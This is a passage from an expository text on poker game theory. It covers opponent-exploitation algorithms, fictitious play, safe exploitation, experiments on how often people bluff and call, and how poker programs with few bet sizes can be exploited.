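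Ganzfried's method searches all possible strategies instead of a few. In a test, it and three older methods played Kuhn's game against 100 randomly generated opponents, for 3,000 hands each. With the pot scaled to 100 chips, a best response to each opponent's true strategy would win 28.8 chips a hand. By the end, the new method was winning 28.7 and the older ones between 26.9 and 27.9. The best equilibrium strategy for each opponent, picked with hindsight, won 8.7.

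All four methods beat the equilibrium strategy from the first hand, before they had any data on the individual opponent. They started with information about how the opponents were generated, and random opponents play so badly that this was enough. The method's long-run guarantee also depends on seeing the right situations often enough, and Ganzfried warns that always playing the best response to the current model may not produce those situations. For example, a first player in Kuhn's game who always checks because it seems best never finds out how the second player responds to a bet.

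Other programs learn to adapt during training. To measure how much *AlphaExploitem* gained from remembering earlier hands, its designers hid those hands from the finished program. In Leduc hold'em, its winnings fell from 1.10 big blinds a hand to 0.54 against types of opponent it had met in training, and from 1.16 to 0.52 against new types. In Kuhn's game, they fell from 0.38 to 0.09 against familiar types. Nearly all of these opponents played fixed strategies. One switched every 50 hands between wild aggression and always folding, regardless of how the program played.

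Against 12 opponents, *StratFormer*, which also plays Leduc, averaged 0.106 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium strategy. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent. Against a player who called slightly too often, the program did 0.171 worse than equilibrium. Its designers suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. Against an equilibrium opponent, it lost 0.05 more than the equilibrium strategy did. The paper leaves opponents who change during a match to future work.

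### The cycle of adjustment

Suppose Ben now learns too. Ann may bet up to 300 chips, and each player eventually notices what the other is doing and then switches to the best reply.

| What has just changed | Ann | Ben | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann notices that Ben folds too often | Bets 100 with every hand | Calls 30% | 62.5 |
| Ben notices the bluffs | Bets 100 with every hand | Calls every bet | −25 |
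| Ann notices the calls | Bets 300 with winners only | Calls every bet | 100 |
| Ben notices that she never bluffs | Bets 300 with winners only | Folds to every bet | 25 |
| Ann notices the folds | Bets 100 with every hand | Folds to every bet | 100 |

Ben then starts calling again, and the cycle repeats from the second row. Each switch is the right response to what the other player was just doing.

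Each player's winnings depend on who notices the other's changes first. If all bets are 100 chips, Ann averages 100 or 50 chips in the stages when she has just adjusted, and −25 or 25 when Ben has. If the four stages last equally long, she averages 37.5, the same as with the equilibrium strategy. If she is quicker and spends two thirds of the time in the stages after her own adjustments, she averages 50 chips. If she spends two thirds of the time in the stages after Ben's, she averages 25. Both of these averages assume that the two stages after Ann's adjustments last equally long, as do the two after Ben's.

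These numbers fit the advice in Phil Galfond's *Want to Win in Theory, or in Real Life?*, which is to exploit weaker players ruthlessly, play defensively against stronger ones because they can punish an adjustment, and do something in between against equals. The advice is difficult to apply because a player has to know whether the opponent is weaker or stronger.

### Fictitious play

The cycle becomes gentler if the players respond to the whole match instead of the last few hands. In *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes the other will keep choosing plans with the same frequencies as in the past and plays the best response to those frequencies.

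In Basic Endgame with pot-sized bets, this gives two simple rules. Ann bets every hand if Ben has called less than half the time, and otherwise bets only her winners. Ben calls if Ann has used the bet-everything plan on more than one hand in six, and otherwise folds. To keep things simple, assume that each player sees the other's plan after every hand, and that a player who is indifferent repeats the last plan. On the first hand, Ann bets everything and Ben folds. From hand 38 onwards, the match goes like this:

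| Hands | Ann | Ben | Bet-everything share so far | Calling rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38–41 | Bets everything | Folds | 17% | 44% |
| 42–47 | Bets everything | Calls | 28% | 51% |
| 48–79 | Bets winners only | Calls | 16% | 71% |
| 80–113 | Bets winners only | Folds | 12% | 50% |
| 114–121 | Bets everything | Folds | 17% | 46% |
| 122–131 | Bets everything | Calls | 24% | 50% |
| 132–187 | Bets winners only | Calls | 17% | 65% |
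| 188–245 | Bets winners only | Folds | 13% | 50% |

The equilibrium frequencies are 16.7 and 50 per cent. The running averages swing around them by smaller and smaller amounts, but the players' actual behaviour doesn't settle. Each stage lasts longer than it did the time before, and from hand 132 to hand 245 Ann doesn't bluff once.

The averages settle because of how two totals grow. The first is what Ann would have won if she had always used the plan that is best against Ben's past choices. The second is what her past plans would have won if Ben had always made the choice that is best against them. Averaged per hand, the first total is at least the value of the game and the second is at most that value. On the next hand, Ann uses the plan from the first total and Ben makes the choice from the second. Both totals then grow by the same amount, because Ann wins exactly what Ben loses.

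The gap between the totals therefore grows only when a player's best plan changes. In this match, the gap is 300 chips after 37 hands, 500 after 113 and 800 after 245. Per hand, it falls from 8.1 chips to 4.4 and then 3.3. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the gap per hand shrinks to zero in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The argument works only for zero-sum games, because in other games the two totals would not grow together.

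Robinson's result assumes that both players follow the procedure. If only Ann does, Ben can predict each of her plans. He calls whenever his past calling rate is below one half, because she is about to bet everything, and folds whenever it is above. He ends up calling half the time, so his record looks perfect. But Ann loses 25 chips on average when he calls and wins 25 when he folds, so she averages zero overall. She would have earned 25 a hand by never betting.

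Programs that use fictitious play to search for an equilibrium therefore keep each player's average strategy rather than the latest one. *AlphaExploitem* mentions one such program, Neural Fictitious Self-Play, which learns a best response and separately learns to imitate its own average play.

### Do bluffs made to be seen pay off later?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's second motive for bluffing suggests that Ann might bluff early in a match hoping for a call, to build a reputation as a player who bluffs (a *table image*). Whether this is profitable depends on how Ben was already playing and how strongly he reacts.

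Suppose he calls 30 per cent of pot-sized bets, and catching one bluff would make him call 70 per cent. Before he catches one, Ann averages 62.5 chips a hand by betting every hand. Afterwards, she can average at most 42.5 with pot-sized bets. Each winning hand earns 40 chips more, but each losing hand earns 40 chips less because she can no longer bluff profitably. She has three losers for every winner, so being caught hurts her. It would help only if she expected more winners than losers.

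If Ben already calls 70 per cent of the time, Ann loses an average of 40 chips per bluff and doesn't need to bluff to persuade him to call.

The best target is a player who calls about half the time but overreacts to what he sees. Ann's bluffs break even against him on average. She loses 100 chips when he calls one, but if he then starts calling 70 per cent of her bets, she can stop bluffing and earn 5 chips a hand more than before, which recovers the loss in 20 hands. If he is just as willing to call bets of 300, she recovers it in about three hands.

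A careful opponent would not react like this. Ben would need to see about 65 of Ann's hands at showdown to tell, by a test as strict as the one above, whether half or a third of her bets are bluffs, so one failed bluff is almost no evidence. A bluff made to be seen therefore relies on Ben reading too much into it, remembering it, and staying at the table long enough for Ann to benefit.

### A habit can be a trap

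Ben can create a false image as well. Suppose he calls only 35 per cent of Ann's bets. This costs him nothing while she plays her equilibrium strategy. After 85 bets she concludes from her test that he folds too much, and she starts betting every hand. He notices and begins to call every time. If she judges him by his average calling rate over the whole match, she needs 26 hands to see it return to one half. She loses 25 chips on each of those hands when she could have won 37.5, so the trap costs her about 1,600 chips.

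Her statistics correctly showed that Ben called too rarely for 85 bets, but no test on those bets could have shown what he would do next. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) notes that existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to deceptive opponents and to errors in the model.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The trap works because an opponent loses nothing by setting it. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm found a way to exploit opponents only after they have lost something by setting it. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), the two had earlier conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, then disproved this themselves in 2015.

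Their method depends on *gifts*, mistakes that cost the opponent something even against an equilibrium strategy. Ann keeps a running total of the gifts she has received and may play an exploitative strategy only if its exploitability is no more than that total. If a hand reveals no new mistake, she assumes that Ben played perfectly against her and subtracts what that would have cost her. On average, then, she can lose no more than Ben has given her.

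In an example from Kuhn's game, the pot is 100 chips and the bet is 50. Ann acts first and follows one of her equilibrium strategies, betting every king and a third of her jacks and checking every queen. She averages 47.2 chips a hand. Ben then calls a bet with a jack, which can't win, and shows it. He holds a jack a third of the time, Ann holds a king in half of those cases, and the call then loses 50 chips. Always making this call would lose him an average of 8.3 chips a hand, so Ann adds 8.3 to her total.

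Ann can exploit such a player by betting queens as well. If Ben always calls with jacks and otherwise plays the equilibrium, this earns her 5.6 chips a hand more than her usual strategy. If he stops calling with jacks and plays the best response, it costs her 2.8 chips a hand. Her 8.3 chips therefore cover the expected loss from three hands of betting queens. If he calls with another jack during those hands, she adds 13.9 chips and can continue. If he doesn't, she returns to her equilibrium strategy, having lost on average only what he gave her. Ben can't profit by pretending to have this habit, because showing it costs him at least as much as he can win back.

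The method protects Ann from the trap, but it also stops her from exploiting some mistakes. In Basic Endgame, an opponent who calls or folds too often isn't giving Ann a gift, because her equilibrium strategy earns the same against any calling rate. Her total therefore stays at zero, and the method never lets her exploit the habits that were worth up to 37.5 chips a hand in the first table. In Kuhn's game, calling with too many queens isn't a gift either.

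Under ordinary poker rules, Ann also can't count every gift, because she doesn't see the cards Ben folds. If he folds a king, he has given her a large gift, but she has to assume he folded a jack. The version of the method that Jeary and Turrini present for poker requires the players to show their cards after every hand.

The original method also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for full no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst result the player's starting strategy could produce. If a perfect opponent could already beat that strategy by 10 chips a hand, their method guarantees only that trying to exploit someone won't make that worst result any worse.

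### Restricted responses

Players who want to exploit habits that aren't gifts have to accept some risk. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates this tradeoff for matching pennies. Suppose Ann believes that her opponent always shows heads. She can trust this belief fully and always show heads, ignore it and show each side half the time, or do something in between. If she is right, trusting the belief fully earns the maximum profit, while ignoring it earns 1 chip a round less. If the opponent always shows tails instead, she falls 2 chips a round short of the best response by trusting the belief fully and 1 chip short by ignoring it. For the best strategies in between, the two shortfalls always add up to 2 chips, so reducing the shortfall when she is right increases the shortfall when she is wrong by the same amount.

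In larger games, Ann can get a better trade-off between exploiting her opponent and being exploitable herself. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes the standard method, the *restricted Nash response*. Ann assumes that her opponent follows her model of him with probability *p*, and is otherwise free to play the best response to her strategy. She then solves this new game for an equilibrium. If *p* is 0, she gets an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if *p* is 1, she gets a best response to the model.

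In Basic Endgame, there is no compromise between equilibrium play and full exploitation. Suppose Ann's model has Ben calling 30 per cent of the time. As long as *p* is below 5/7, the free opponent can call often enough to bring the overall calling rate up to one half, so she should keep to her equilibrium strategy. Above 5/7 he can't, so she should bluff with every losing hand.

In Leduc, which has many more decisions to adjust, the two aims conflict much less. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* reports that against a player who called far too often, a restricted response with *p* = 0.5 captured 46 per cent of the best response's gain with only 6 per cent of its exploitability. A best response plays an extreme strategy at every decision, even where the model provides almost no basis for doing so. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the same pattern in earlier work and suggests how to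 extend the idea to several opponents, each with a separate probability of following the model.

These figures assume that the model is correct. The program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* has to build its own model during the match. It counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in 12 types of situation, and treats a frequency as a habit only when the whole margin of error around it lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the mildest habit that fits the data and computes restricted responses for several values of *p*. Before playing a response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and rejects any that could lose more than 0.15 antes a hand.

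The designers tested it in ten 800-hand matches against each of 24 fixed opponents. The table gives its average gain over equilibrium, in antes per hand, during the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response, only after test hands prove a profit | 0.034 | no limit set |
| Best response to the model on half the hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
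| Restricted response with a limit of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The restricted response earned nearly as much as playing the best response half the time, with less than a tenth of the exposure. But it won only 18 per cent of what a player with perfect knowledge would have won, and it gained against only 13 of the 24 opponents.

Most of the shortfall came from slow detection. Telling a frequency of 28 per cent from one of 10 takes 29 observations by the simple formula at the start of this section. The program needs about 1,000, because it tracks 30 frequencies at once, may check them after any hand, and requires the extra margin. Eight hundred hands provide only a few dozen observations of each situation. In a separate test against 12 opponents with mild habits spread over many decisions, the program found something to exploit in one of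 them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents each made a blunder worth at least 1.3 antes a hand to a perfect exploiter. These blunders came up so rarely that the program won nothing from them in 800 hands.

### When the opponent changes on purpose

The designers also tested the program against the trap described above, in which an opponent showed a strong habit until the program began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 antes a hand over the match. Without the limit, the same program lost an average of 1.25 antes a hand, and more than 3 on some hands.

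The limit holds however wrong the model is, because the program checks the strategy it is about to play, not the reasoning behind it. But the limit applies to each hand separately, so an opponent who kept the program fooled could in theory win 0.15 antes on every hand, or 120 antes in an 800-hand match. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the whole match could cost the player no more than the opponent had already given away. The check also requires computing the exact best response, which takes milliseconds in Leduc but is infeasible in full no-limit hold'em.

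Limiting the losses doesn't help the program detect a change in the opponent's play. In another test, the opponent played the equilibrium for 400 hands and then developed a strong habit. The 400 earlier hands diluted the evidence of the habit so much that the program couldn't confirm it and kept playing its equilibrium strategy.

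## Do people bluff and call as often as theory says?

Simple poker games have exact equilibrium rates for bluffing and calling, so experimenters can have people play one for money and count how often they do each. Van Essen and Wooders (*Blind Stealing*, 2013) did this with two groups of students in Arizona. The 34 people in the first group, called "poker players" below, had played poker for more than four years on average, and most of them played online for more than five hours a week. The 42 people in the second group, called "students" below, had no poker experience.

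The pack had one ace and three kings. The bettor anted 1 chip and the caller 2, like the small and big blinds in hold'em, and each got one card. The bettor could fold or bet 3 chips, the size of the pot. The caller could then fold or call by adding 2 chips. After a call, an ace won the pot of 8 chips, and two kings split it.

Betting with a king is the bluff in this game. It can make an opponent who also has a king fold and give up half of the pot, but it never makes a better hand fold, because a player with an ace always calls.

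Suppose a caller holding a king calls with probability *c*. A bettor who bets with a king faces the ace one time in three and loses 3 chips. Otherwise she faces another king and wins 3 chips if the caller folds or 1 if he calls. She wins 1 − 4*c*/3 chips on average, so she is indifferent between betting and folding when *c* is 75 per cent. A caller with a king wins 2 chips against another king and loses 2 against an ace, so he is indifferent between calling and folding when the bettor is equally likely to hold either. When he has a king, she is twice as likely to have been dealt a king as an ace, so she should bluff with half of her kings. At equilibrium, the bettor makes an average profit of 1/8 of a chip per hand, about 4 per cent of the pot.

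### The equilibrium of a 200-hand match

Each player started with 100 chips and played up to 200 hands against one opponent, swapping seats after every hand. At the end, one of the two won 50 dollars, and each player's chance of winning equalled her share of the chips. Every chip added half a percentage point to her chance, so she had no reason to avoid risk, though she might in a tournament.

In a match this long, players could react to earlier hands, and they saw each other's cards only after a call. Van Essen and Wooders prove that it is still an equilibrium for both players to use the one-hand strategies every time and ignore earlier hands. The proof works backwards from hand 200. In that hand, the bettor can guarantee an average profit of 1/8 of a chip, and the caller can keep her average loss from exceeding that amount. Each player's chance of winning the prize at the start of the hand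 therefore depends only on her chips and her seat.

In hand 199, the players are again competing only for chips. The bettor can guarantee a profit of 1/8, which she will give back on average when she becomes the caller in the last hand. The same reasoning applies to every earlier pair of hands. At the start, each player has an even chance of winning the prize, and neither can improve that chance by changing only her own strategy.

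This is also the only *stationary* equilibrium, meaning one in which a player's choice depends only on her card and her seat. If both players use stationary strategies, one hand doesn't affect how they play the next, so each hand must be in equilibrium by itself, and the one-hand game has only one equilibrium. There may be other equilibria in which players react to past hands, but any would also give each player an even chance.

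The proof depends on how the match ends. Van Essen and Wooders checked the stacks only before odd-numbered hands and would stop the match if either player had fewer than 8 chips, so both players always had the same number of turns in each seat. Nobody ran out of chips in the end. A player can lose up to 4 chips in a hand, but stopping whenever somebody had fewer than 4 would have given players a reason to fold just to end the match. Suppose the bettor has exactly 4 chips in hand 199 and holds a king. If she folds, she has 3 chips left, the match stops, and her chance of the prize is 1.5 per cent. If she bets, her chance is 1.46 per cent. She should always fold, because this spares her a turn in the caller's seat.

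### Too many bluffs, but nearly the right number of calls

Nobody had much trouble with the ace. The poker players never folded it, and the students did so only nine times. With kings, the two groups played as follows:

| | Bluffs with a king | Calls with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Poker players, hands 1–100 | 65.5% | 73.3% |
| Poker players, hands 101–200 | 65.7% | 75.3% |
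| Poker players, whole match | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Students, hands 1–100 | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| Students, hands 101–200 | 65.3% | 77.0% |
| Students, whole match | 69.0% | 78.5% |

The poker players called almost exactly as often as they should have, but bluffed far too often. The students at first called and bluffed too often. By the second half, their average rates were statistically indistinguishable from those of the poker players, which means they still bluffed too often. Even this much improvement is unusual. *Factors in Learning Dynamics Influencing Relative Strengths of Strategies in Poker Simulation* (2023) reports in a short review that most participants in poker experiments failed to improve even with feedback over many rounds.

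Bluffing with 65 per cent of kings is expensive only if callers respond by calling with every king, which few of them did.

Players had little to gain by calling more often. If a poker player had called every bet from an opponent who bluffed at the average rate, he would have gained 3.9 chips over a whole match, worth 98 cents. The excess bluffing was also hard to detect. At equilibrium, the bettor bets 62.5 per cent of all her hands, including aces, while a player who bluffs with 65.6 per cent of her kings bets 74 per cent. Using the same test that took 85 bets to detect a caller's habit, the opponent would need to watch about 127 hands to tell these rates apart from the number of bets alone, but he watched only 100. The cards he saw after calling would have helped, but the match was still short for finding such a small error.

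### Large differences between players

A group can call at the correct rate on average even if few of its members do. In the first 100 hands, 13 of the 34 poker players called at a rate that differed significantly from 75 per cent, seven of them too often and six too rarely. Chance alone would produce about two such players. The students varied more, with 19 of 42 differing significantly in the first half and 24 in the second.

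The same was true of bluffing, though most of those errors were towards bluffing too much. A player held about 37 kings as the bettor in the first 100 hands, so someone bluffing at the equilibrium rate of 50 per cent would usually have bluffed with between 34 and 66 per cent of them. Eighteen poker players differed significantly from 50 per cent, and 17 of these bluffed too much. Among the students, 30 differed significantly and 28 of these bluffed too much. In the second half, the two groups had nearly the same average, but 71 per cent of the students still differed significantly from equilibrium, compared with 56 per cent of the poker players.

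Four students and one poker player called every bet. Against such a player, the bettor should bet only aces, which doubles her average profit from 1/8 of a chip to 1/4. Three students bluffed with every king. Their opponents could eliminate the bettor's advantage by calling every time. The poker player who always called happened to be facing someone who bluffed too often, so always calling was the best response.

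Other players had patterns that an opponent could exploit from one hand to the next. Four students and two poker players always bluffed with a king if they had folded their previous king. Since they never folded an ace, a fold showed that they had held a king, so they would bet their next hand whatever it was. An opponent who noticed this and held a king would win an average of 2/3 of a chip by calling that next bet, instead of breaking even.

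Van Essen and Wooders also looked for less obvious patterns by counting *runs*, unbroken series of the same choice. A player has too many runs if she switches choices too often and too few if she switches too rarely. Four poker players failed this test as bettors and another four as callers, when one or two failures in each role would be expected by chance. In each role, three of the four had too few runs. The students did about as well.

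An opponent would have found these patterns hard to spot, because he usually didn't know which card the player held. Players got aces at random and nearly always bet or called with them. When Van Essen and Wooders repeated the test for each group on all choices, whatever the card, they found no significant pattern. People did much worse in an earlier card game without hidden hands, in which 15 of 50 players failed the same test. Van Essen and Wooders suspect that changing seats after every hand helped their players avoid patterns.

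### Why did they bluff so much?

Random errors can't explain these results. If people chose between betting and folding a king at random, they would bluff half the time, which is the correct rate in this game. Van Essen and Wooders also tried a standard model in which players make fewer errors when the errors cost more. In that model, players can bluff up to about 60 per cent of the time, but only if their opponents call less than 75 per cent of the time.

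Assuming that people enjoy betting wouldn't explain the high bluffing rate either. At equilibrium, the bettor must bluff at a rate that leaves the caller indifferent between calling and folding. If she enjoys betting, the caller must call more often to discourage her, but her bluffing rate stays the same. If callers particularly hate calling and being shown an ace, however, the bettor can bluff more before they become willing to call. To explain a bluffing rate of 65 per cent, this dislike would have to be as bad as losing an extra 0.6 chips, or 15 cents, which Van Essen and Wooders consider implausibly large.

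In an earlier experiment, Rapoport, Erev, Abraham and Olsen (1997) had students play a simplified poker game in which only the first player had private information. These informed players bluffed too little, while their opponents called too much. Inexperienced players therefore called too often in both experiments, but they bluffed too much only in the later one.

One possible reason is that bluffs fail less often in the blind-stealing game. When the caller plays correctly, a bettor who bluffs with a king loses 3 chips a third of the time, wins 1 half the time, when another king calls, and wins 3 a sixth of the time. She only breaks even on average, but two times in three she does better than if she had folded. In Basic Endgame, where only the bettor has private information, a pot-sized bluff fails half the time. People who pay more attention to how often they lose than to how much would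 therefore bluff more in the blind-stealing game.

The wording may also matter. Van Essen and Wooders used the language of real poker, while Rapoport and colleagues presented their game mostly in abstract terms. A player told she is in the small blind may feel that she is expected to steal. But the experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters.

Some evidence suggests that players brought their habits into the experiment. Sixteen of the poker players provided records of their online games, which showed how often they chose to put money in the pot before any shared cards appeared. Players who did this one percentage point more often also bluffed about one percentage point more often in the experiment. How often they tried to steal the blinds online did not predict their bluffing, although that sounds more like the experimental game. With only 16 players,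 neither result is very secure.

### Professionals in an unfamiliar game

The best poker players don't necessarily randomise well in other games. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) recruited 130 players at the 2006 World Series of Poker. The players averaged 25 hours of poker a week, and 11 had won a major event.

In a game called Hide and Seek, two players each choose a red or a black card and reveal them together. In equilibrium, both choose red two thirds of the time. The poker players chose red only 56 per cent of the time, and a group of students chose it 61 per cent of the time. More than half of the players in each group differed significantly from equilibrium.

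Perhaps the professionals were exploiting errors they had noticed in their opponents' play. To test this, Levitt and colleagues had 34 of them play against computers. Some faced a program that started with the equilibrium strategy and then exploited their mistakes. These players knew this but still didn't play the equilibrium strategy.

The others faced a program that chose each colour half the time. A player who always chose the better colour for her role would have won 75 per cent of the rounds on average, but these players won 50.9 per cent. They did better in a game with four cards, winning 57.5 per cent where the best response would have won 62.5 per cent.

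These games have no strong or weak hands, so they contain no bluffs. They test whether skill at poker carries over to other games that require unpredictable play, and Levitt and colleagues think the unfamiliar setting kept the professionals from using what they knew. For this reason, Van Essen and Wooders designed their game to resemble poker. Their poker players started closer to equilibrium than the students did, but Van Essen and Wooders did not also test the players in an abstract version of the game, so the effect of the setting remains uncertain.

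Levitt and colleagues also cite a 2008 analysis by Hirschberg and others, which covered thousands of decisions in two-player online hold'em with fixed bet sizes. When players mixed between actions, the actions earned them about the same, as the indifference condition requires. This suggests that their opponents, taken together, were responding at about the right rates, though individual opponents may often have been wrong, as in the blind-stealing game.

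### Which weak hands do people bluff with?

A player can bluff at the right rate but with the wrong hands. In *Effects of Testosterone Administration on Strategic Gambling in Poker Play* (2016), van Honk, Will and colleagues report that twenty young women did this in an experiment. They played a game from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Each player gets a random number between 0 and 1 as her hand, and both bid 10 or 30 points at the same time. If the bids are equal, the higher number wins. If they differ, the low bidder can fold and lose 10, or raise her bid to 30 and compare hands.

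At equilibrium, a player bids high with every hand above 2/3 and with a quarter of her weaker hands, chosen at random. After a low bid, she never calls. In the placebo sessions, the women bid high with 92.9 per cent of their strong hands and bluffed with 25.9 per cent of their weaker ones. Both rates are close to equilibrium, but the women bluffed much more often with the better of their weaker hands than with the worst.

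They also called some high bids, although they should always have folded. With a hand of 0.5, for example, calling an equilibrium opponent loses an average of 15 points, while folding loses 10. Since the only possible mistake was to call too much, this result is weaker evidence of a general urge to call than the students' 78.5 per cent in the blind-stealing game, where they could also have called too little.

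A dose of testosterone made the women call more often and bluff less with their worst hands, but their overall bluffing rate hardly changed. Van Honk and colleagues think the hormone made them care more about their reputation, since being caught bluffing with a terrible hand is embarrassing. An opponent who only counted bluffs would have missed the change.

### Bluffing in ordinary hold'em

Full hold'em is closer to the game people play, but how often they should bluff in it is harder to determine. In *To Bluff like a Man or Fold like a Girl?*, 502 players from online poker forums watched four simulated hands and decided whether to bet on the last round with a very weak hand. They bluffed 45 per cent of the time. Bluffing rose by 3.9 percentage points with each extra point on a ten-point scale of experience.

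To estimate what these bluffs would cost, the researchers followed the advice of two professionals and assumed that a player in this position has a strong hand half the time and always bets it. Bets averaged about 0.7 times the pot of about 302 dollars, so by the formula for Basic Endgame the player should bluff with about 41 per cent of weak hands. Players bluffed 43 per cent of the time against opponents with male avatars, and a caller would gain about 7 dollars per bet by calling every time. Against female avatars, they bluffed 49 per cent of the time, and the caller would gain about 28 dollars per bet.

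These figures depend heavily on the assumption about how often players have strong hands. If they had a strong hand only a third of the time, they should bluff with about 20 per cent of their weak hands, and 45 per cent would be far too many. The money was also hypothetical, which may have made people bolder.

The avatars gave players no information about the cards, and most players denied that gender had influenced them. An opponent's appearance can sway callers too. In *Human Wagering Behavior Depends on Opponents' Faces*, every opponent bet 5,000 chips on every hand, regardless of the cards, and players never saw their results. They couldn't have learned from the game that a trustworthy face meant a strong hand, but they decided whether to call as if it did.

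The simulated hands also showed that bluffing often and bluffing big are separate habits, so an opponent shouldn't assume that someone who makes large bluffs also makes many. Palomäki, Yan and Laakasuo (2016), in *Machiavelli as a poker mate*, gave the same players a questionnaire about how manipulative they were. Each extra point on its seven-point scale went with bluffs about 11 dollars larger but no more frequent. Higher scores on the part about desire for control went with more frequent bluffs but not larger ones. Manipulativeness explained only about 2 per cent of the differences in bluff size, so knowing how manipulative a player is would be of little use at the table.

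Records of real games avoid the problem of imaginary money. Hirose (2025), in *Human Behavior vs Game Theory Optimal*, compared betting in more than 8,000 online no-limit hands with the recommendations of solvers, programs that compute approximate equilibrium strategies. Players bet more often than the solvers recommended, mostly after the first three or four shared cards appeared. They adjusted in the right direction from one situation to another, and after the fourth card they overbet less often when the pot was larger. Hirose played and recorded all the hands himself, so they may not be typical of online poker. The comparison also counts all bets, so it doesn't show how many of the extra bets were bluffs.

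### What are these errors worth?

We can use the blind-stealing game to calculate how much each error loses. The table shows how much more than at equilibrium an opponent could win over 100 hands in the relevant seat if the player making the error never changes the habit.

| Habit | Best response | Gain in chips | Gain in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average poker player calls 74.3% | Bet every king | 0.4 | 0.09 |
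| Average student calls 78.5% | Bet only aces | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| Player always calls | Bet only aces | 12.5 | 3.13 |
| Average poker player bluffs 65.6% | Call every bet | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| Average student bluffs 69.0% | Call every bet | 4.7 | 1.19 |
| Player always bluffs | Call every bet | 12.5 | 3.13 |

The evidence favours starting with fewer bluffs against inexperienced players, because such players called too often both here and in the experiment by Rapoport and colleagues. But the gain is small against an average student, and a bettor earns seven times as much if she finds one of the few who always call. She has no reason to adjust against an experienced player until she learns something about that individual, because experienced players call as often as they should on average, and their errors go both ways.

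When a player bluffs too much, the main beneficiary is an opponent who calls. If players can check, an opponent can also benefit by sometimes checking a strong hand to let the player bluff. Bluffing too much is a less universal error than calling too often, because players in Rapoport and colleagues' game bluffed too little. Their opponents should have responded by calling less, but they called more.

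The most profitable response to someone who calls too much is to make larger value bets, but none of these experiments tests this. Van Essen and Wooders fixed the bet at 3 chips, and the experiment with simulated hold'em hands recorded how much people bet but not how real opponents responded.

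## What has computer poker shown about bet sizes and adaptation?

Researchers can examine a poker program more closely than they can examine a human player. They can have it play hundreds of thousands of hands and, if its designers agree, look up how often it would call with each possible hand. Such tests showed that leading programs could lose heavily to an opponent who knew how they played, partly because their strategies accounted for only a few bet sizes.

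Poker players usually measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands. A strong professional wins about 5, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). A player who folds every hand of a two-player game loses 75.

### A short menu of bets

In two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a player never has more than three choices, and the game has about 10¹⁴ decision points. Lisý and Bowling report more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points in the no-limit version used in computer competitions, where each player starts with 20,000 chips and may bet almost any number of them.

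Designers therefore had their programs solve a smaller game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, usually set as fractions of the pot. During play, the program had to treat any other bet as one of those sizes. For example, it might treat a $150 bet as a $200 bet, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018).

A bettor loses little by using only a few bet sizes. In the random-number games, always betting the pot is nearly as good as being free to choose any size. Having only a few sizes causes problems when the program has to respond to a bet, because its opponent chooses the size. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives the example of a bet of 12,000 chips when the nearest sizes the program considers are 10,000 and 15,000. If the program treats the bet as either of these, it misjudges how many chips it needs to call.

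Suppose Ben is such a program, playing Basic Endgame with 100 chips in the pot and 900 in each stack. His menu has only two bets, one of 100, which he calls 50 per cent of the time, and one of 900, which he calls 10 per cent of the time. He treats any bet up to 300 as a bet of 100 and any larger bet as a bet of 900. He therefore calls 50 per cent of the time against a bet of 300, although the correct rate is 25 per cent.

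If Ann bets 300 with her winners and 301 with her losers, Ben calls the 300 bet half the time, which earns her an extra 150 chips on average. He folds to the 301 bet nine times in ten, so each bluff earns her about 60 chips. If she has a winner a quarter of the time, she averages 107 chips a hand, compared with 47.5 at equilibrium. That average is more than the whole pot.

Some designers had their programs choose at random between the two nearest sizes, a method called *soft translation*. If Ben treats a bet of 300 as 100 three times in eight and as 900 otherwise, he calls exactly 25 per cent of the time. But misreading the bet can still hurt him in the next round. Suppose he treats it as 100 and calls. He then plans for a pot of 300 with 800 chips behind, while the real pot is 700 with 600 behind. If Ann bets everything, he should call 54 per cent of the time but calls only 27 per cent,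 so a bluff of 600 earns her an average of 345 chips.

### How much did the missing sizes cost?

Lisý and Bowling measured this weakness by testing a program that distinguished every possible hand but planned only for pot-sized and all-in bets. Its opponent used the method that picks the bet with the best immediate prospects against a known strategy. The opponent plays legal poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The table gives these winnings in big blinds per 100 hands, with stacks of 100 big blinds.

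| Bets the opponent may make | Opponent wins |
|---|---|
| Only those on the program's menu (exact best response) | 9 |
| 56 sizes | 240 |
| 56 sizes, against soft translation | 198 |
| The minimum, 2, 4 or 8 times the pot, or all-in | 185 |

The program would have lost less than a third as much by folding every hand. A few unplanned sizes caused most of the loss, just as Ann needed only two against Ben. The opponent's method is also far from perfect. Limited to the sizes on the menu, it lost 54, while an exact best response would have won 9.

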